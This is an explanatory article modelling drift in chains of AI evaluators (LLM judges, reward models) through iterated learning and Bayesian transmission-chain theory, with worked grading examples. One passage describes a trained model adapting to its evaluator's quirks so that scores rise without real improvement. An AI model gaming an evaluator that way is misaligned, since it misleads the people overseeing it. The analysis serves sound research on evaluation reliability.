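# Iterated learning and transmission chains as a model of evaluator drift

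## What a transmission chain is and how AI evaluators could form one

A transmission chain is a sequence of learners in which each receives its material from the one before and passes its own version on. In the children's game of telephone, for example, players whisper a sentence from one to the next, and the final sentence usually differs from the original. Psychologists turned the game into a laboratory method. In the typical version, which Acerbi (2022) describes in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, a first participant gets a short story and retells it to a second, who retells it to a third. The experimenter keeps every version and can trace how the story changed.

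The method goes back to Frederic Bartlett, a Cambridge psychologist, who called it serial reproduction and reported it in his book *Remembering* (1932). Bartlett showed someone a drawing or a text, such as a Native American folk tale or an account of a sporting event, asked them to reproduce it from memory, and gave that reproduction to the next person to remember. The reproductions lost details, and what remained moved toward participants' existing expectations. *Iterated learning and the evolution of language* (Kirby, Griffiths and Smith, 2014) describes how drawings, for instance, could turn into conventional pictures of familiar things. Bartlett concluded that people rebuild a memory from a few retained pieces and fill the gaps with what such stories usually contain.

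Copying errors alone would not have moved Bartlett's drawings in a shared direction. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which each participant resized a picture of a handaxe to match the previous participant's. People cannot see size differences below about 3%, so everyone makes small errors, which are as likely to enlarge the axe as to shrink it. The theory behind the experiment predicts that the axe will grow in some chains and shrink in others while the average size stays the same, and the spread between chains did widen as predicted. Either kind of change can carry a chain away from its starting point, but where it will end up is predictable only when the changes share a direction.

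### Iterated learning

Bartlett's participants were trying to give back the same story. A child learning a language has a different job. She hears a limited number of sentences, works out the rules behind them, and then produces sentences that nobody ever said to her, which other children learn from in turn. The linguist Simon Kirby built a computer simulation of this process and called it the iterated learning model. Iterated learning is a transmission chain in which each learner infers a hypothesis from the previous learner's output and produces new output from it:

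$$d_0 \to h_1 \to d_1 \to h_2 \to d_2 \to \cdots$$

Here $d_0$ is the material the first learner sees, $h_1$ is the hypothesis that learner forms, and $d_1$ is the material that learner produces for the next one.

In the simulation in Kirby (2001), *Spontaneous evolution of linguistic structure*, languages began as random pairings of signals with meanings and became increasingly compositional, so that parts of a signal came to stand for parts of its meaning, as "cyan" and "pentagon" do in "cyan pentagon". This happened without biological evolution, natural selection or any reward for communicating well. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) explains why. A language with rules survives even when learners see only a fraction of it, because they can work out the rest, whereas a language of arbitrary labels survives only if every learner encounters every label.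 In later simulations, the less each learner saw, the faster the rules appeared, up to some limit.

The model's vocabulary applies equally well outside language. Suppose a school replaces its history examiner every few years and gives each new examiner no instructions, only a stack of essays marked by the last one. The new examiner is the *learner*, and the marked essays are the *data*. The rule she works out from them, perhaps "reward accurate use of sources", is her *hypothesis*. She marks new essays by that rule, and a stack of those goes to her successor. Each round of learning and passing on is a *generation*, which may include several learners.

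The *bottleneck* is the limit on how much evidence passes from one generation to the next, in this case the number of essays in the stack. Twenty essays cannot settle every question about marking. If the well-sourced essays are also the long ones, then "reward sources" and "reward length" fit the evidence equally well, and the examiner has to lean toward one. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis over another that fits the same evidence. An examiner who has always admired thoroughness will probably lean toward length, and her successor will then see a stack in which longer essays do get higher marks.

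Mathematical versions of the model represent inductive bias by a *prior*, the probability a learner assigns to each hypothesis before seeing any evidence. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, recommend interpreting the prior as the amount of evidence a learner would need to adopt the hypothesis. The examiner who admires thoroughness needs two or three essays to believe that length counts in a student's favour, and many more to believe that it counts against the student.

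Griffiths and Kalish make this exact with an example of a learner choosing between two languages. Suppose the learner gives the favoured language a prior of $\alpha$, and speakers make mistakes with probability $\varepsilon$. After one observation that contradicts the favoured language, the learner still finds it more probable only if $\varepsilon > 1 - \alpha$. With a prior of 0.9, this happens whenever speakers err more than a tenth of the time. The prior need not be innate. They use it to cover everything that affects how easily a learner comes to a hypothesis, including limited memory and experience from other domains.

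### Models that judge models

An AI evaluator is a model that scores or compares outputs, most often the outputs of other models. One common kind is the LLM judge, a large language model that receives its instructions in a prompt. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the basic case as a function:

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

The judge $J$ reads an item $x$ and a context $C$, and returns a verdict $\hat{y}$, which may be a score, a preference or a critique. The context can include reference answers, worked examples or a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that the judge is told to apply.

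The other common kind is the reward model, which developers train to give scores, usually so that another model can learn from them. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) describes a recent example that reads a conversation and two candidate answers, reasons about them in writing, then scores each answer and states a preference. The researchers froze this reward model and trained a second model to produce answers that it rates highly.

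An evaluator's *standard* is the rule it in effect applies when it gives verdicts. The *human criteria* are the standard that the people who set up the evaluation want, as shown by their own judgments. A rubric is an attempt to write the human criteria down, and it can fail. For example, a judge whose rubric mentions only accuracy may still give higher marks to longer answers. Many judges have few written criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) contrasts rubric-guided evaluation with the typical LLM judge, whose criteria stay implicit.

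Models took over this work mostly because people are slow and expensive and tend to disagree with one another. Older automatic measures, such as the BLEU score for translation, are cheap, but they compare a text with a reference and work poorly on open-ended writing. An LLM judge can apply written instructions about quality to any number of answers, and its judgment is near-human on many open-ended tasks, according to You and colleagues. Developers now use the verdicts to compare models, to supply rewards in reinforcement learning and to filter machine-written training data. The last two uses matter most for a chain because they help make the next model.

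### Three routes from one evaluator to the next

In the formula, an earlier evaluator can influence a later one by changing the context $C$, through examples or the rubric, or by changing the judge $J$ itself.

**Verdicts in the prompt.** The simplest route is to show one evaluator's verdicts to the next as examples. Some judges already keep findings and selected evaluation experience in memory for later use, as You and colleagues report. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether earlier scores affect a later judge. They had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note saying that the text was a revision and giving its earlier score. That score was random and always below the pass mark of 4. It should have made no difference, but seven of the eight models scored lower when they saw it. Claude-4.5-Sonnet's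 scores fell by 0.71 points on average and its pass rate by 22 percentage points, while Llama-3.1-8B's scores hardly changed.

This is good evidence that earlier verdicts influence later evaluations, but weaker evidence that a standard is passed on. In the closer analysis, which covered only some models and tasks, adding the note shifted scores markedly, but changing the number in it made comparatively little difference. Those judges seem to have become harsher on learning that the text had failed before, with little regard to how badly it had failed. A further test, on company data with human labels, looks more like inheritance. When the note carried a wrong label, judges switched to it in about 10% of the cases they had been getting right.

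A transmission chain can form when a developer trains one evaluator on another's verdicts. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) describes this as a widespread use of LLM judges, which label the better of two answers so that a reward model can learn from the labels. The researchers took 20,000 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had already labelled, relabelled them with judges written as computer programs, and trained a small reward model on each set of labels. The programs' labels cost about a fiftieth as much, and the reward models trained on them scored roughly four points higher on a separate benchmark. So a standard can improve by at least one measure when it passes through a cheaper evaluator, though this experiment tested only one step of a chain.

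A model can also revise the written criteria the next evaluator applies. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) do this in *PromptOps*, a system for maintaining LLM judges in use. In one procedure, a stronger model reads the current rubric and a batch of past cases, then writes twelve candidate rubrics, six from scratch and six as revisions. The system tests the candidates and the current rubric on the same cases and keeps the best. It repeats this procedure six times over 500 conversation turns, so a judge can have up to seven versions of its rubric, including the original.

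That is already a short chain of standards, but it has a large safeguard because human ratings supply both the feedback and the test at every pass. Such ratings are *anchor data*, human-labelled cases that enter a chain, or are used to test it, independently of earlier evaluators. If a second model supplied the ratings instead, the procedure would run the same way, and no step in it would detect the change.

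Suppose that a first evaluator learns from human judgments, a second from the first one's verdicts, and so on for ten generations. This chain works like the one formed by the school's history examiners. The evaluator's standard is the hypothesis, and the verdicts or rubric it learns from are the data. The bottleneck is the number of examples that fit in a prompt, the number of labelled pairs, or the length of a rubric. Each model also has inductive biases from its training, perhaps toward long or fluent answers. Would such a chain keep the human criteria it began with?

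Griffiths and Kalish proved that, for one idealised kind of learner, a chain ends up reflecting the learners' prior wherever it started. Closer to current practice, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that when models evaluate models that evaluate models, the judges can come to agree with each other while moving away from human judgment, as a preference such as fluency over accuracy grows. The paper describes this as a risk and does not measure it. The arrangement becomes a transmission chain when the checked verdicts are used to train or prompt the next judge, since a model can check another's verdict without learning from it. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys several methods that use verdicts this way, including some that train a judge on its own verdicts.

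A chain's drift from the human criteria might also be hard to detect. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) points out that as LLM judges replace human annotators, the human ratings that could serve as reference points may no longer be collected.

### Evaluator drift and what resembles it

From here on, *evaluator drift* means a change in the standard across generations of evaluators, measured against fixed human criteria. Other problems produce similar symptoms, including what Kleinkop and colleagues call "judge drift", in which a fixed judge loses agreement with people because the stream of cases has changed. For example, users may start asking for different things, or the company may change its policy. The judge still applies the same standard, but that standard no longer suits the work. In the school, an examiner with unchanged habits would suddenly receive essays on a new syllabus.

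A model may also adapt to its evaluator. When developers train a model against a frozen evaluator, as in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, only the model changes. It shifts toward whatever the evaluator scores highly, including any quirks in the scoring. If the evaluator favors long essays, for example, the model will write long essays. This can happen even with a well-calibrated evaluator, according to *EPC* (2026), which proposes a way to measure how far an agent has adapted to its evaluator's preferences. Scores may rise while people see no improvement, which from outside can look the same as the evaluator becoming lenient.

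The problems can also make each other worse. If a model that has learned to please a judge later serves as a judge itself, the habits it learned may become part of the next standard in the chain.

To tell them apart, developers can keep a set of human-labelled cases and run both the old and new evaluators on it. An evaluator whose standard hasn't changed will give much the same verdicts on this set as before, even if the incoming cases or the model in training have changed. If the new evaluator agrees with the human labels less than the old one did, the standard has changed. The test only detects changes on the kinds of case in the set, so an evaluator whose standard has changed only on other kinds will still pass.

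## Why chains of learners converge on their prior

Suppose the school keeps replacing its history examiner for centuries, and each new examiner draws sensible conclusions from the essays the previous one marked. Griffiths and Kalish proved that if the examiners share a prior and choose their standards in a particular way, the probability that a given standard is in use eventually depends only on the prior. The proof uses only Bayes' rule, five lines of algebra and a standard fact about random processes.

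### How one examiner learns

The two-language example from Griffiths and Kalish also works for two grading standards. The lenient standard passes any essay with a clear argument, while the strict one also requires sources. Both fail a muddled essay and pass a clear one with sources, so they differ only on clear essays without sources. Suppose these make up half of all essays. The examiners give the lenient standard a prior of 0.6, and on 5% of essays they mistakenly record the opposite of their standard's verdict. Each examiner inherits a single marked essay.

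Bayes' rule describes how she should combine that essay with her prior:

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

Here $P(h)$ is the prior probability of a hypothesis $h$, in this case one of the two standards. The likelihood $P(d \mid h)$ is the probability of the data $d$ if that hypothesis is true. $P(d)$ is the probability of the data averaged over all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors. The *posterior* $P(h \mid d)$ is the probability the learner gives to the hypothesis after seeing the data.

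Say the inherited essay is clear, has no sources and got a fail. A strict examiner fails such essays 95% of the time, and a lenient one fails them only by mistake, 5% of the time. The posterior probability of the lenient standard is therefore

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.6}{0.05 \times 0.6 + 0.95 \times 0.4} \approx 0.07$$

If the same essay had passed, the probability would be about 0.97. An essay that the standards agree on gives her no evidence, so the probability stays at 0.6.

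She still has to mark by one standard or the other, and Bayes' rule alone doesn't determine which. The theorem concerns *sampling learners*, which pick a hypothesis at random in proportion to its posterior probability. After the failed essay, a sampling examiner becomes lenient about 7 times in 100. Griffiths and Kalish point out that people in learning experiments often behave much like this, which psychologists call probability matching. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) investigates whether language models do too. A chain of maximising learners, which always pick the most probable hypothesis, can converge on something other than the prior.

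### The proof

The fourth examiner never sees what the first one did. She sees only what the third one marked, so the probabilities for her standard depend on the third examiner's standard and on nothing earlier. Mathematicians call a random sequence with this property a Markov chain. The chance of moving from a hypothesis $h$ to a hypothesis $h'$ in one generation is

$$Q(h' \mid h) = \sum_{d} P(h' \mid d)\,P(d \mid h)$$

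To get the probability that a learner with hypothesis $h$ is followed by one with hypothesis $h'$, we multiply the probability of each data set the first learner could produce by the chance that the next learner would infer $h'$ from it, and add up the results.

Now imagine a thousand schools, each with its own chain of examiners. Some schools have a lenient examiner this year and some a strict one. When every school replaces its examiner, some will switch standards, but the switches may cancel out and leave the totals as they were. A *stationary distribution* is a set of probabilities for the chain's states that no longer changes from one generation to the next. Griffiths and Kalish showed that the prior is one. Suppose that the current learners hold each hypothesis $h$ with its prior probability $P(h)$. Then the probability that a learner in the next generation holds $h'$ is

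$$
\begin{aligned}
P(h_{n+1} = h') &= \sum_{h} \sum_{d} P(h' \mid d)\,P(d \mid h)\,P(h) \\
&= \sum_{d} P(h' \mid d) \sum_{h} P(d \mid h)\,P(h) \\
&= \sum_{d} P(h' \mid d)\,P(d) \\
&= \sum_{d} P(d \mid h')\,P(h') \\
&= P(h')
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line sums the probability of reaching $h'$ over every possible previous hypothesis and set of data. The second only reorders the sum. In the third, the inner sum becomes $P(d)$ by definition. The fourth applies Bayes' rule, and $P(d)$ cancels. This leaves $P(h')$ multiplied by the total probability of all possible data, which is 1.

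This also follows, without algebra, from the fact that a Bayesian can't expect, on average, to change her mind. If she expected tomorrow's evidence to make her more confident in the lenient standard, she should already be more confident. So her posteriors, averaged over all the evidence she might see, must equal her prior. When the previous generation's standards follow the prior, the new examiners see exactly the mixture of evidence they would have predicted, so their choices follow the prior too.

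The two $P(d)$ terms cancel only if both generations share a prior and the new learner knows how verdicts are produced, including how often examiners make mistakes. The $P(d)$ in the third line comes from the previous generation, while the $P(d)$ in Bayes' rule comes from the new learner's own beliefs. If an examiner thought her predecessor never made mistakes, she would treat a single odd verdict as stronger evidence than it is, and the terms would no longer cancel.

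Examiners don't have to calculate with Bayes' rule for these results to be relevant. Griffiths and Kalish use the rule to describe the problem a learner solves, and expect the results to matter wherever the actual process comes close to that solution. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), which applies the theorem to language models, cites work by Ferdinand and colleagues (2019) that found the same kind of dynamics in learners that use gradient-based optimisation, the method used to train neural networks. That is a reason to expect a pull toward the learner's biases in such systems, but not the exact limit in the proof, which requires sampling.

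### How fast the first standard fades

So far the proof shows only that a chain whose hypotheses already follow the prior will keep following it. It doesn't yet show that a chain that starts elsewhere will converge on the prior, and some never do. If examiners never made mistakes and inherited only essays on which the standards differ, a strict examiner could never pass on an essay that looked lenient, so every strict chain would stay strict. A chain would also fail to converge if each examiner always adopted the opposite of her predecessor's standard, because anyone who knew the first standard could work out the current one by counting examiners.

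The theorem therefore requires a chain that can get from any hypothesis with a prior above zero to any other such hypothesis, in one or more steps, and that has no fixed cycle. A finite-state Markov chain that meets both conditions approaches its stationary distribution from any starting point. A learner that gives the human criteria zero prior probability will never adopt them, whatever data it sees.

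The two grading standards meet the conditions, and it's easy to follow what happens. Suppose the current examiner is strict. Half the time, the essay she passes on is one on which the standards agree, and her successor becomes lenient with probability 0.6. With probability 0.475 it is an unsourced essay that she failed, which makes a lenient successor unlikely, at 0.07. With probability 0.025 it is an unsourced essay that she passed by mistake, and a lenient successor is then very likely, at 0.97. Altogether:

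$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.475 \times 0.07 + 0.025 \times 0.97 \approx 0.36$$

The same sum for a lenient examiner comes to 0.76. If $p_t$ is the probability that the examiner after $t$ steps is lenient, the next value is

$$p_{t+1} = 0.36\,(1 - p_t) + 0.76\,p_t$$

This equation leaves only the prior, 0.6, unchanged, and each step multiplies the distance from it by about 0.40. That multiplier is the second eigenvalue of the table of transition probabilities, usually written $\lambda_2$, and it measures how much of the starting point's influence remains after each generation. A chain that starts with a strict examiner is lenient with probability 0.36 after one step, 0.50 after two and 0.56 after three. For a chain that starts with a lenient examiner, the probabilities are 0.76, 0.66 and 0.63. After three changes of examiner, the first examiner's standard therefore changes the probability of leniency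 by only about six percentage points.

Once 600 of the thousand schools have lenient examiners and 400 have strict ones, the switches between them balance. Each year about 144 lenient schools turn strict and about 144 strict schools turn lenient, because strict schools are fewer but more likely to switch. *Gibbs Sampling, Exponential Families and Orthogonal Polynomials* (Diaconis, Khare and Saloff-Coste, 2008) shows that the same balance holds between every pair of hypotheses in a chain of this kind, even when there are more than two.

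Griffiths and Kalish give a general formula for the eigenvalue in the two-hypothesis case, which simplifies to

$$\lambda_2 = (1 - s)\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{a(1-a)}\right)$$

where $s$ is the share of essays on which the standards agree, $\varepsilon$ is the error rate, and $a$ is the overall probability, under the prior, that an unsourced essay passes (0.59 in this example). More careful marking has a surprisingly small effect here. Cutting mistakes from one in twenty to one in a thousand raises $\lambda_2$ only from 0.40 to 0.50, because half the essays carry no evidence about the standard however carefully the examiner marks them. Choosing better essays does more. If every examiner passed on an unsourced essay, $\lambda_2$ would be 0.80 even with the original error rate, and a strict chain would be lenient with probability 0.29 after three steps instead of 0.56.

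With both improvements, $\lambda_2$ rises to 0.996. The chain still converges on the prior, but it takes about 166 generations to cover half the distance. Only a chain with no mistakes and no uninformative essays would keep its first standard indefinitely.

### The link to Gibbs sampling

Griffiths and Kalish also recognised the procedure as Gibbs sampling, a method statisticians already use to draw random samples from a joint distribution of several quantities when drawing them all at once is difficult. The statistician draws one quantity from its distribution given the others, which stay fixed, then does the same for the next and keeps cycling through them. According to Diaconis and colleagues, the physicist Roy Glauber introduced the method in 1963 to simulate a model of magnetism.

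With two quantities, a hypothesis and some data, the method alternates between two draws. It draws a hypothesis given the data, then new data given the hypothesis. An examiner who samples a standard from the marked essays performs the hypothesis draw. When she marks new essays by that standard, she performs the data draw. The chain is therefore a Gibbs sampler for the joint distribution

$$P(d, h) = P(d \mid h)\,P(h)$$

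and the hypotheses in it follow $P(h)$, the prior. The data converge as well. In the long run, the verdicts look as they would if each examiner had ignored her predecessor, drawn a standard from the prior and marked by that. This result about data also covers learners that never commit to one hypothesis and instead predict by averaging over all of them.

The comparison helps explain why the founder's standard disappears. In ordinary statistical work, as Diaconis and colleagues note, statisticians usually want to sample from a posterior. Their real observations stay fixed while the sampler runs, and the samples settle on what those observations support. In the school, each generation replaces the entire stack of essays, including those the founder marked. No fixed observations remain, so the posterior is just the prior. If every new examiner's stack included some of the original essays, the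 posterior would depend on those essays as well.

Statisticians had studied for years how fast Gibbs samplers converge, so Griffiths and Kalish could use their results. By standard measures, the distance between the chain's distribution and its limit shrinks geometrically, or by at least a constant proportion in each generation, as it did with the two grading standards. That proportion varies widely from case to case.

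Psychologists use chains to measure what people expect. If a chain ends up at the prior, an experimenter can learn the prior by running the chain and seeing where it settles. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* describes the same technique for language models, with chains that estimate proportions, everyday quantities and the strength of causes. The method relies on the learners being samplers, so the paper tests whether they are.

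Griffiths and Kalish also extend the result from a single chain to a very large population in which each learner learns from a randomly chosen member of the population as it was a moment earlier. The share of the population that holds each hypothesis then converges to that hypothesis's prior probability. A pool of evaluators that learn from one another's verdicts would therefore have the same limit as a chain, as long as the other conditions hold and no standard attracts more imitators than another.

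### A pass mark that drifts

A single essay is a very narrow bottleneck, and developers usually have far more than one verdict to train an evaluator on. The following example uses invented numbers to show the effect of adding examples.

Suppose an evaluator's standard is just a pass mark, the score out of 100 that an answer needs. The evaluation's designers want it to be 70. The evaluators' prior is a bell curve centred on 80 with a standard deviation of 10, so they would need a fair amount of evidence to settle on 60. Each example that one evaluator gives the next is a reading of the first evaluator's pass mark, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 20.

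A new evaluator that sees $n$ examples, with an average reading of $\bar{x}$, arrives at a posterior whose mean is

$$w\,\bar{x} + (1 - w) \times 80, \qquad w = \frac{n/20^2}{n/20^2 + 1/10^2} = \frac{n}{n+4}$$

The 4 is the noise variance divided by the prior variance, 400/100, so the prior counts for as much as four examples. An evaluator with sixteen real examples in effect adds four imaginary ones that average 80, and its successor does the same.

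Since the readings average out to the previous evaluator's mark, the expected distance from 80 shrinks by the factor $w$ in each generation. Starting from the human mark of 70, the expected mark after $t$ generations is

$$80 - 10\,w^t$$

| Examples per generation | $w$ | Expected mark after 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 | Generations to close half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 75.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 1 |
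| 16 | 0.80 | 72.0 | 78.9 | 80.0 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 70.4 | 73.2 | 79.8 | 18 |
| 400 | 0.99 | 70.1 | 70.9 | 76.3 | 70 |

Xu and Griffiths (2010), in *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction*, derived a weight of this kind for a version of Bartlett's procedure in which each person remembers and reproduces a single quantity. Noisier perception makes the chain converge faster, because each person relies less on what they saw, while a wider prior makes it converge more slowly. If the evaluators' prior had a standard deviation of 20 instead of 10, it would carry only as much weight as one example, and ten generations with sixteen examples each would take the expected mark to about 74.5 rather than 78.9.

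Xu and Griffiths also stress that leaning toward the prior is not necessarily a fault in the learner. Where the prior matches how things usually are, it corrects for noise and makes each reconstruction more accurate. Likewise, if most pass marks lie near 80, an evaluator that learns a pass mark directly from a few human examples will on average guess more accurately by leaning toward 80. Repetition causes the problem, because every generation applies the prior again but only the first sees the human examples. The tenth evaluator learns from readings that the previous nine have already corrected toward 80, and it corrects them again.

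### More examples only buy time

The time it takes to close half the gap (the table's last column) grows almost in proportion to the number of examples (the first column). For large $n$, every extra hundred examples adds about 17 generations. With 400 examples, ten generations move the expected mark by less than a point, and a developer who planned to retrain an evaluator only ten times might accept that. But the expected mark still converges to 80 for any finite number of examples.

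*A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2005), which contains an earlier and shorter version of the proof, shows the same pattern in a simulated chain of language learners. The learners could choose among 260 languages, of which 4 were compositional and 256 paired signals with meanings arbitrarily. The compositional languages together had half of the prior probability. Over 10,000 generations, the languages appeared about as often as the prior predicted, whether each learner saw one, three or ten examples. More examples only made each language last longer once it had appeared. When the compositional languages' share of the prior was reduced to 1%, they became rare.

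That result fits poorly with Kirby's explanation of compositional language, which attributes compositionality largely to the bottleneck. With sampling learners, a tighter bottleneck makes the chain converge faster on whatever the prior favours, but doesn't change what that is. Griffiths and Kalish suspect that the programs in the earlier simulations had a built-in bias towards compositional languages, although those programs were not straightforwardly Bayesian and may not have met the theorem's conditions.

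Starting further from the prior delays convergence only slightly. If people wanted a pass mark of 60, the initial gap would be 20 points instead of 10, but with sixteen examples per generation the chain would need only about three more generations to come equally close to 80. Diaconis and colleagues prove more generally that, when the prior and the noise are both bell curves, the time to convergence grows only with the logarithm of the starting distance.

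They also analyse a learner with no prior preference. In evaluation terms, its standard is a pass rate, and it initially considers every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. Each learner sees the previous learner's 100 verdicts, samples a rate from its posterior and issues 100 verdicts of its own. If the chain starts with 100 passes, the distribution of the number of passes after 50 generations still differs from its limit by at least 0.18, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. After 200 generations, the difference is below 0.02. The number of generations needed to approach the limit is proportional to the number of verdicts per generation.

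If the evaluators in a chain have no biases, the chain converges on a flat distribution, in which it is as likely to pass 3 answers in 100 as 50 or 97. Removing an evaluator's biases, even if that were possible, would therefore not be enough to preserve the human criteria, because the standard could still drift in any direction.

### A single chain keeps moving

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* summarises the theorem as the convergence of the chain of posteriors to the prior. More precisely, the probability of finding a given hypothesis at a given generation converges to that hypothesis's prior probability, which is easiest to see by running many chains side by side. Each learner still responds to its evidence, and its posterior differs from its prior whenever that evidence is informative.

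*Model 16*, an online tutorial on Bayesian iterated learning, shows the difference between a single chain and the distribution across many chains, using a language in which a verb can come before or after its subject. Each learner hears ten sentences, estimates how common each order is and produces ten more. With a flat prior and five sentences of each order to start, the number of subject-first sentences in one chain was 8, 9, 5, 7, 3, 2, 7, 2, 5, 0 over the first ten learners, and it was still fluctuating at the twentieth. Across 10,000 such chains, the distribution of counts became flat within a few generations and then barely changed.

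The tutorial also repeats the simulation with a prior that strongly favours consistency but doesn't favour either order. Most chains then end up with all ten sentences in the same order, but the average across all chains stays close to five sentences in each order, as it does with the flat prior. A developer who tracked only the average pass rate of many evaluator chains could miss a change like this, because the average might stay at 50% while half the evaluators began passing nearly everything and the other half almost nothing.

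The pass marks in the illustration have the same spread if the evaluators are sampling learners. After ten generations with sixteen examples each, the expected mark is 78.9, with a standard deviation of 9.9 across chains. About 18% of chains have a mark below 70, so they have become more lenient than the people wanted, even though the prior pulls toward strictness. Each chain's mark keeps moving indefinitely, even after it reaches 80, because an evaluator at 80 typically hands over to one whose mark is several points higher or lower.

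With 400 examples, random movement dominates the early generations. After ten generations, the expected mark has risen by only 0.9 points, while the standard deviation across chains is 4.2 points and about two in five chains have moved down. Someone who watched one of these chains might reasonably conclude that the standard was changing at random, or that the evaluators leaned toward leniency. The pull toward 80 would show up only over many more generations or in the average of many chains.

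A long period without change isn't good evidence that a chain has converged. In the simulation with 260 languages, when learners saw ten examples each, some compositional languages stayed dominant for hundreds of generations before another took over. Griffiths and Kalish remark that many earlier studies of language evolution ended their simulations once the language stopped changing, but a chain that can reach every hypothesis should never stop changing permanently. An evaluator's standard may hold steady through five rounds of retraining simply because the bottleneck is wide, meaning that each round passes on many examples. A better test would be to start several chains from very different standards and see whether they come to cover the same range.

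## When a chain settles somewhere other than the prior

The theorem assumes that examiners share a prior, know how often their predecessors make mistakes, learn from one predecessor at a time, inherit the same number of essays in every generation and choose their standards by sampling. Real evaluators will probably break several of these conditions at once. Breaking just one can change where the chain settles, even though no new human judgments enter it.

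### Learners that pick the most probable standard

Suppose the history examiners stop sampling, and each adopts whichever standard is more probable given the essay she inherits. As before, each gives the lenient standard a prior of 0.6, makes mistakes on 5% of essays, and inherits one essay, which half the time carries no evidence about the standard.

An examiner who inherits an uninformative essay now always becomes lenient, whereas a sampling examiner would have become strict 40% of the time. A lenient examiner therefore succeeds a strict one whenever the essay is uninformative or the strict examiner marked it wrongly, which has a probability of 0.525. A strict examiner succeeds a lenient one only after a mistake on an informative essay, with a probability of 0.025. In the long run, the lenient standard's share is

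$$\frac{0.525}{0.525 + 0.025} \approx 0.95$$

Griffiths and Kalish give the general formula, in which $s$ is again the share of uninformative essays and $\varepsilon$ the error rate:

$$\frac{s + (1-s)\,\varepsilon}{s + 2(1-s)\,\varepsilon}$$

When examiners' prior favours leniency but is below 0.95, its exact value doesn't affect the long-run share of lenient examiners. A prior of 0.51 leads to the same share as a prior of 0.94. Above 0.95, no single essay can persuade an examiner to be strict, and everyone after the first is lenient. Careful marking makes the imbalance worse. If examiners make one mistake in a thousand, the lenient share rises to 0.999, because lenient examiners almost never produce an essay that looks strict, while strict ones still pass on an uninformative essay half the time.

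Unlike with sampling learners, the amount and kind of evidence now affect the limit. With ten essays per generation instead of one, the lenient share falls to about 0.85. If examiners pass on one essay and it's always informative, the share is exactly one half, and the prior has no influence. With two informative essays, the share jumps to 0.975, because the two can contradict each other, and the prior then determines which hypothesis the examiner chooses. Ferdinand and Zuidema (2009), in *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule*, found the same jump with three hypotheses whose priors were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Chains of maximising learners spent a third of their time on each hypothesis when one observation passed between generations. With two observations, the shares were 0.83, 0.15 and 0.03.

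Maximising can greatly exaggerate the prior, though it doesn't always. Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, studied languages that express four meanings, each with one of four classes of signal. A fully regular language uses the same class for all four meanings. The learners' prior weakly favoured regularity, giving each fully regular language a probability of 0.0058 and each fully irregular one 0.0034. Only four of the 256 possible languages are fully regular, so together they had about 2% of the prior. With maximising learners, those four languages made up 58% of the long-run distribution when each learner saw ten examples, and 84% when each saw three.

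With maximising learners, the bottleneck can matter as much as Kirby's simulations suggested. Dowman and colleagues conclude that a nearly universal feature of language is poor evidence of a strong innate bias, because transmission can magnify a weak one. In their model, the ranking of languages by prior probability often matters more than the size of the differences between those probabilities. Some difference is still necessary, since with a flat prior the final distribution favoured no language either.

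Griffiths and Kalish connect maximising chains to stochastic expectation–maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between filling in missing data at random and choosing the best-fitting hypothesis. A chain of maximising learners does this with no real observations. Results about the procedure suggest that the chain should spend most of its time near the peak of the prior. In the pass-mark example, the expected mark moves from 70 toward 80 exactly as fast as it did with sampling learners, but individual chains stay closer to 80. With sixteen examples per generation, their long-run standard deviation is 6.7 points, compared with 10 for sampling learners.

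A language model judge run at zero temperature always outputs its most probable next word, which makes it closer to a maximising learner than to a sampling one. A slight preference for long answers could therefore come to dominate a chain of such judges. The same may hold for reward models, since Griffiths and Kalish note that one can interpret the usual methods of training neural networks as a form of maximising.

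### Learners that misjudge their evidence

A chain can settle away from the prior even when the learners share that prior and sample honestly, if they are wrong about where their evidence comes from. *When extremists win*, by Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, simulates a jury whose twelve members vote one after another, each able to see the previous vote. All have heard the same trial, and each gives the plaintiff a 60% chance of being in the right. The previous vote adds no new evidence, but the jurors treat it as an independent opinion that is correct 90% of the time.

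A juror who sees a vote for the defendant votes for the plaintiff with probability 0.14, and one who sees a vote for the plaintiff votes for the defendant with probability 0.07. The plaintiff's long-run share of votes is therefore 67% instead of 60%. The votes also cluster, so the most likely outcome is a unanimous vote for the plaintiff, and the next most likely is a unanimous vote for the defendant. Each juror in effect counts the same evidence twice, once directly and once through a neighbour who also heard it.

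LLM judges that read one another's verdicts on the same answer could likewise become far more unanimous than the answer itself warrants.

### Learners with different priors

A chain of learners with different priors can settle away from the average of those priors. In another simulation by Navarro and colleagues, learners estimated how often speakers of an artificial language follow a grammatical rule, and each passed ten sentences to the next. Half of the learners expected 67% of sentences to follow the rule, with a weak prior worth three sentences of evidence. The other half expected 9%, with a stronger prior worth eleven sentences. The average expectation was 38%, but the mixed chain settled at 27%.

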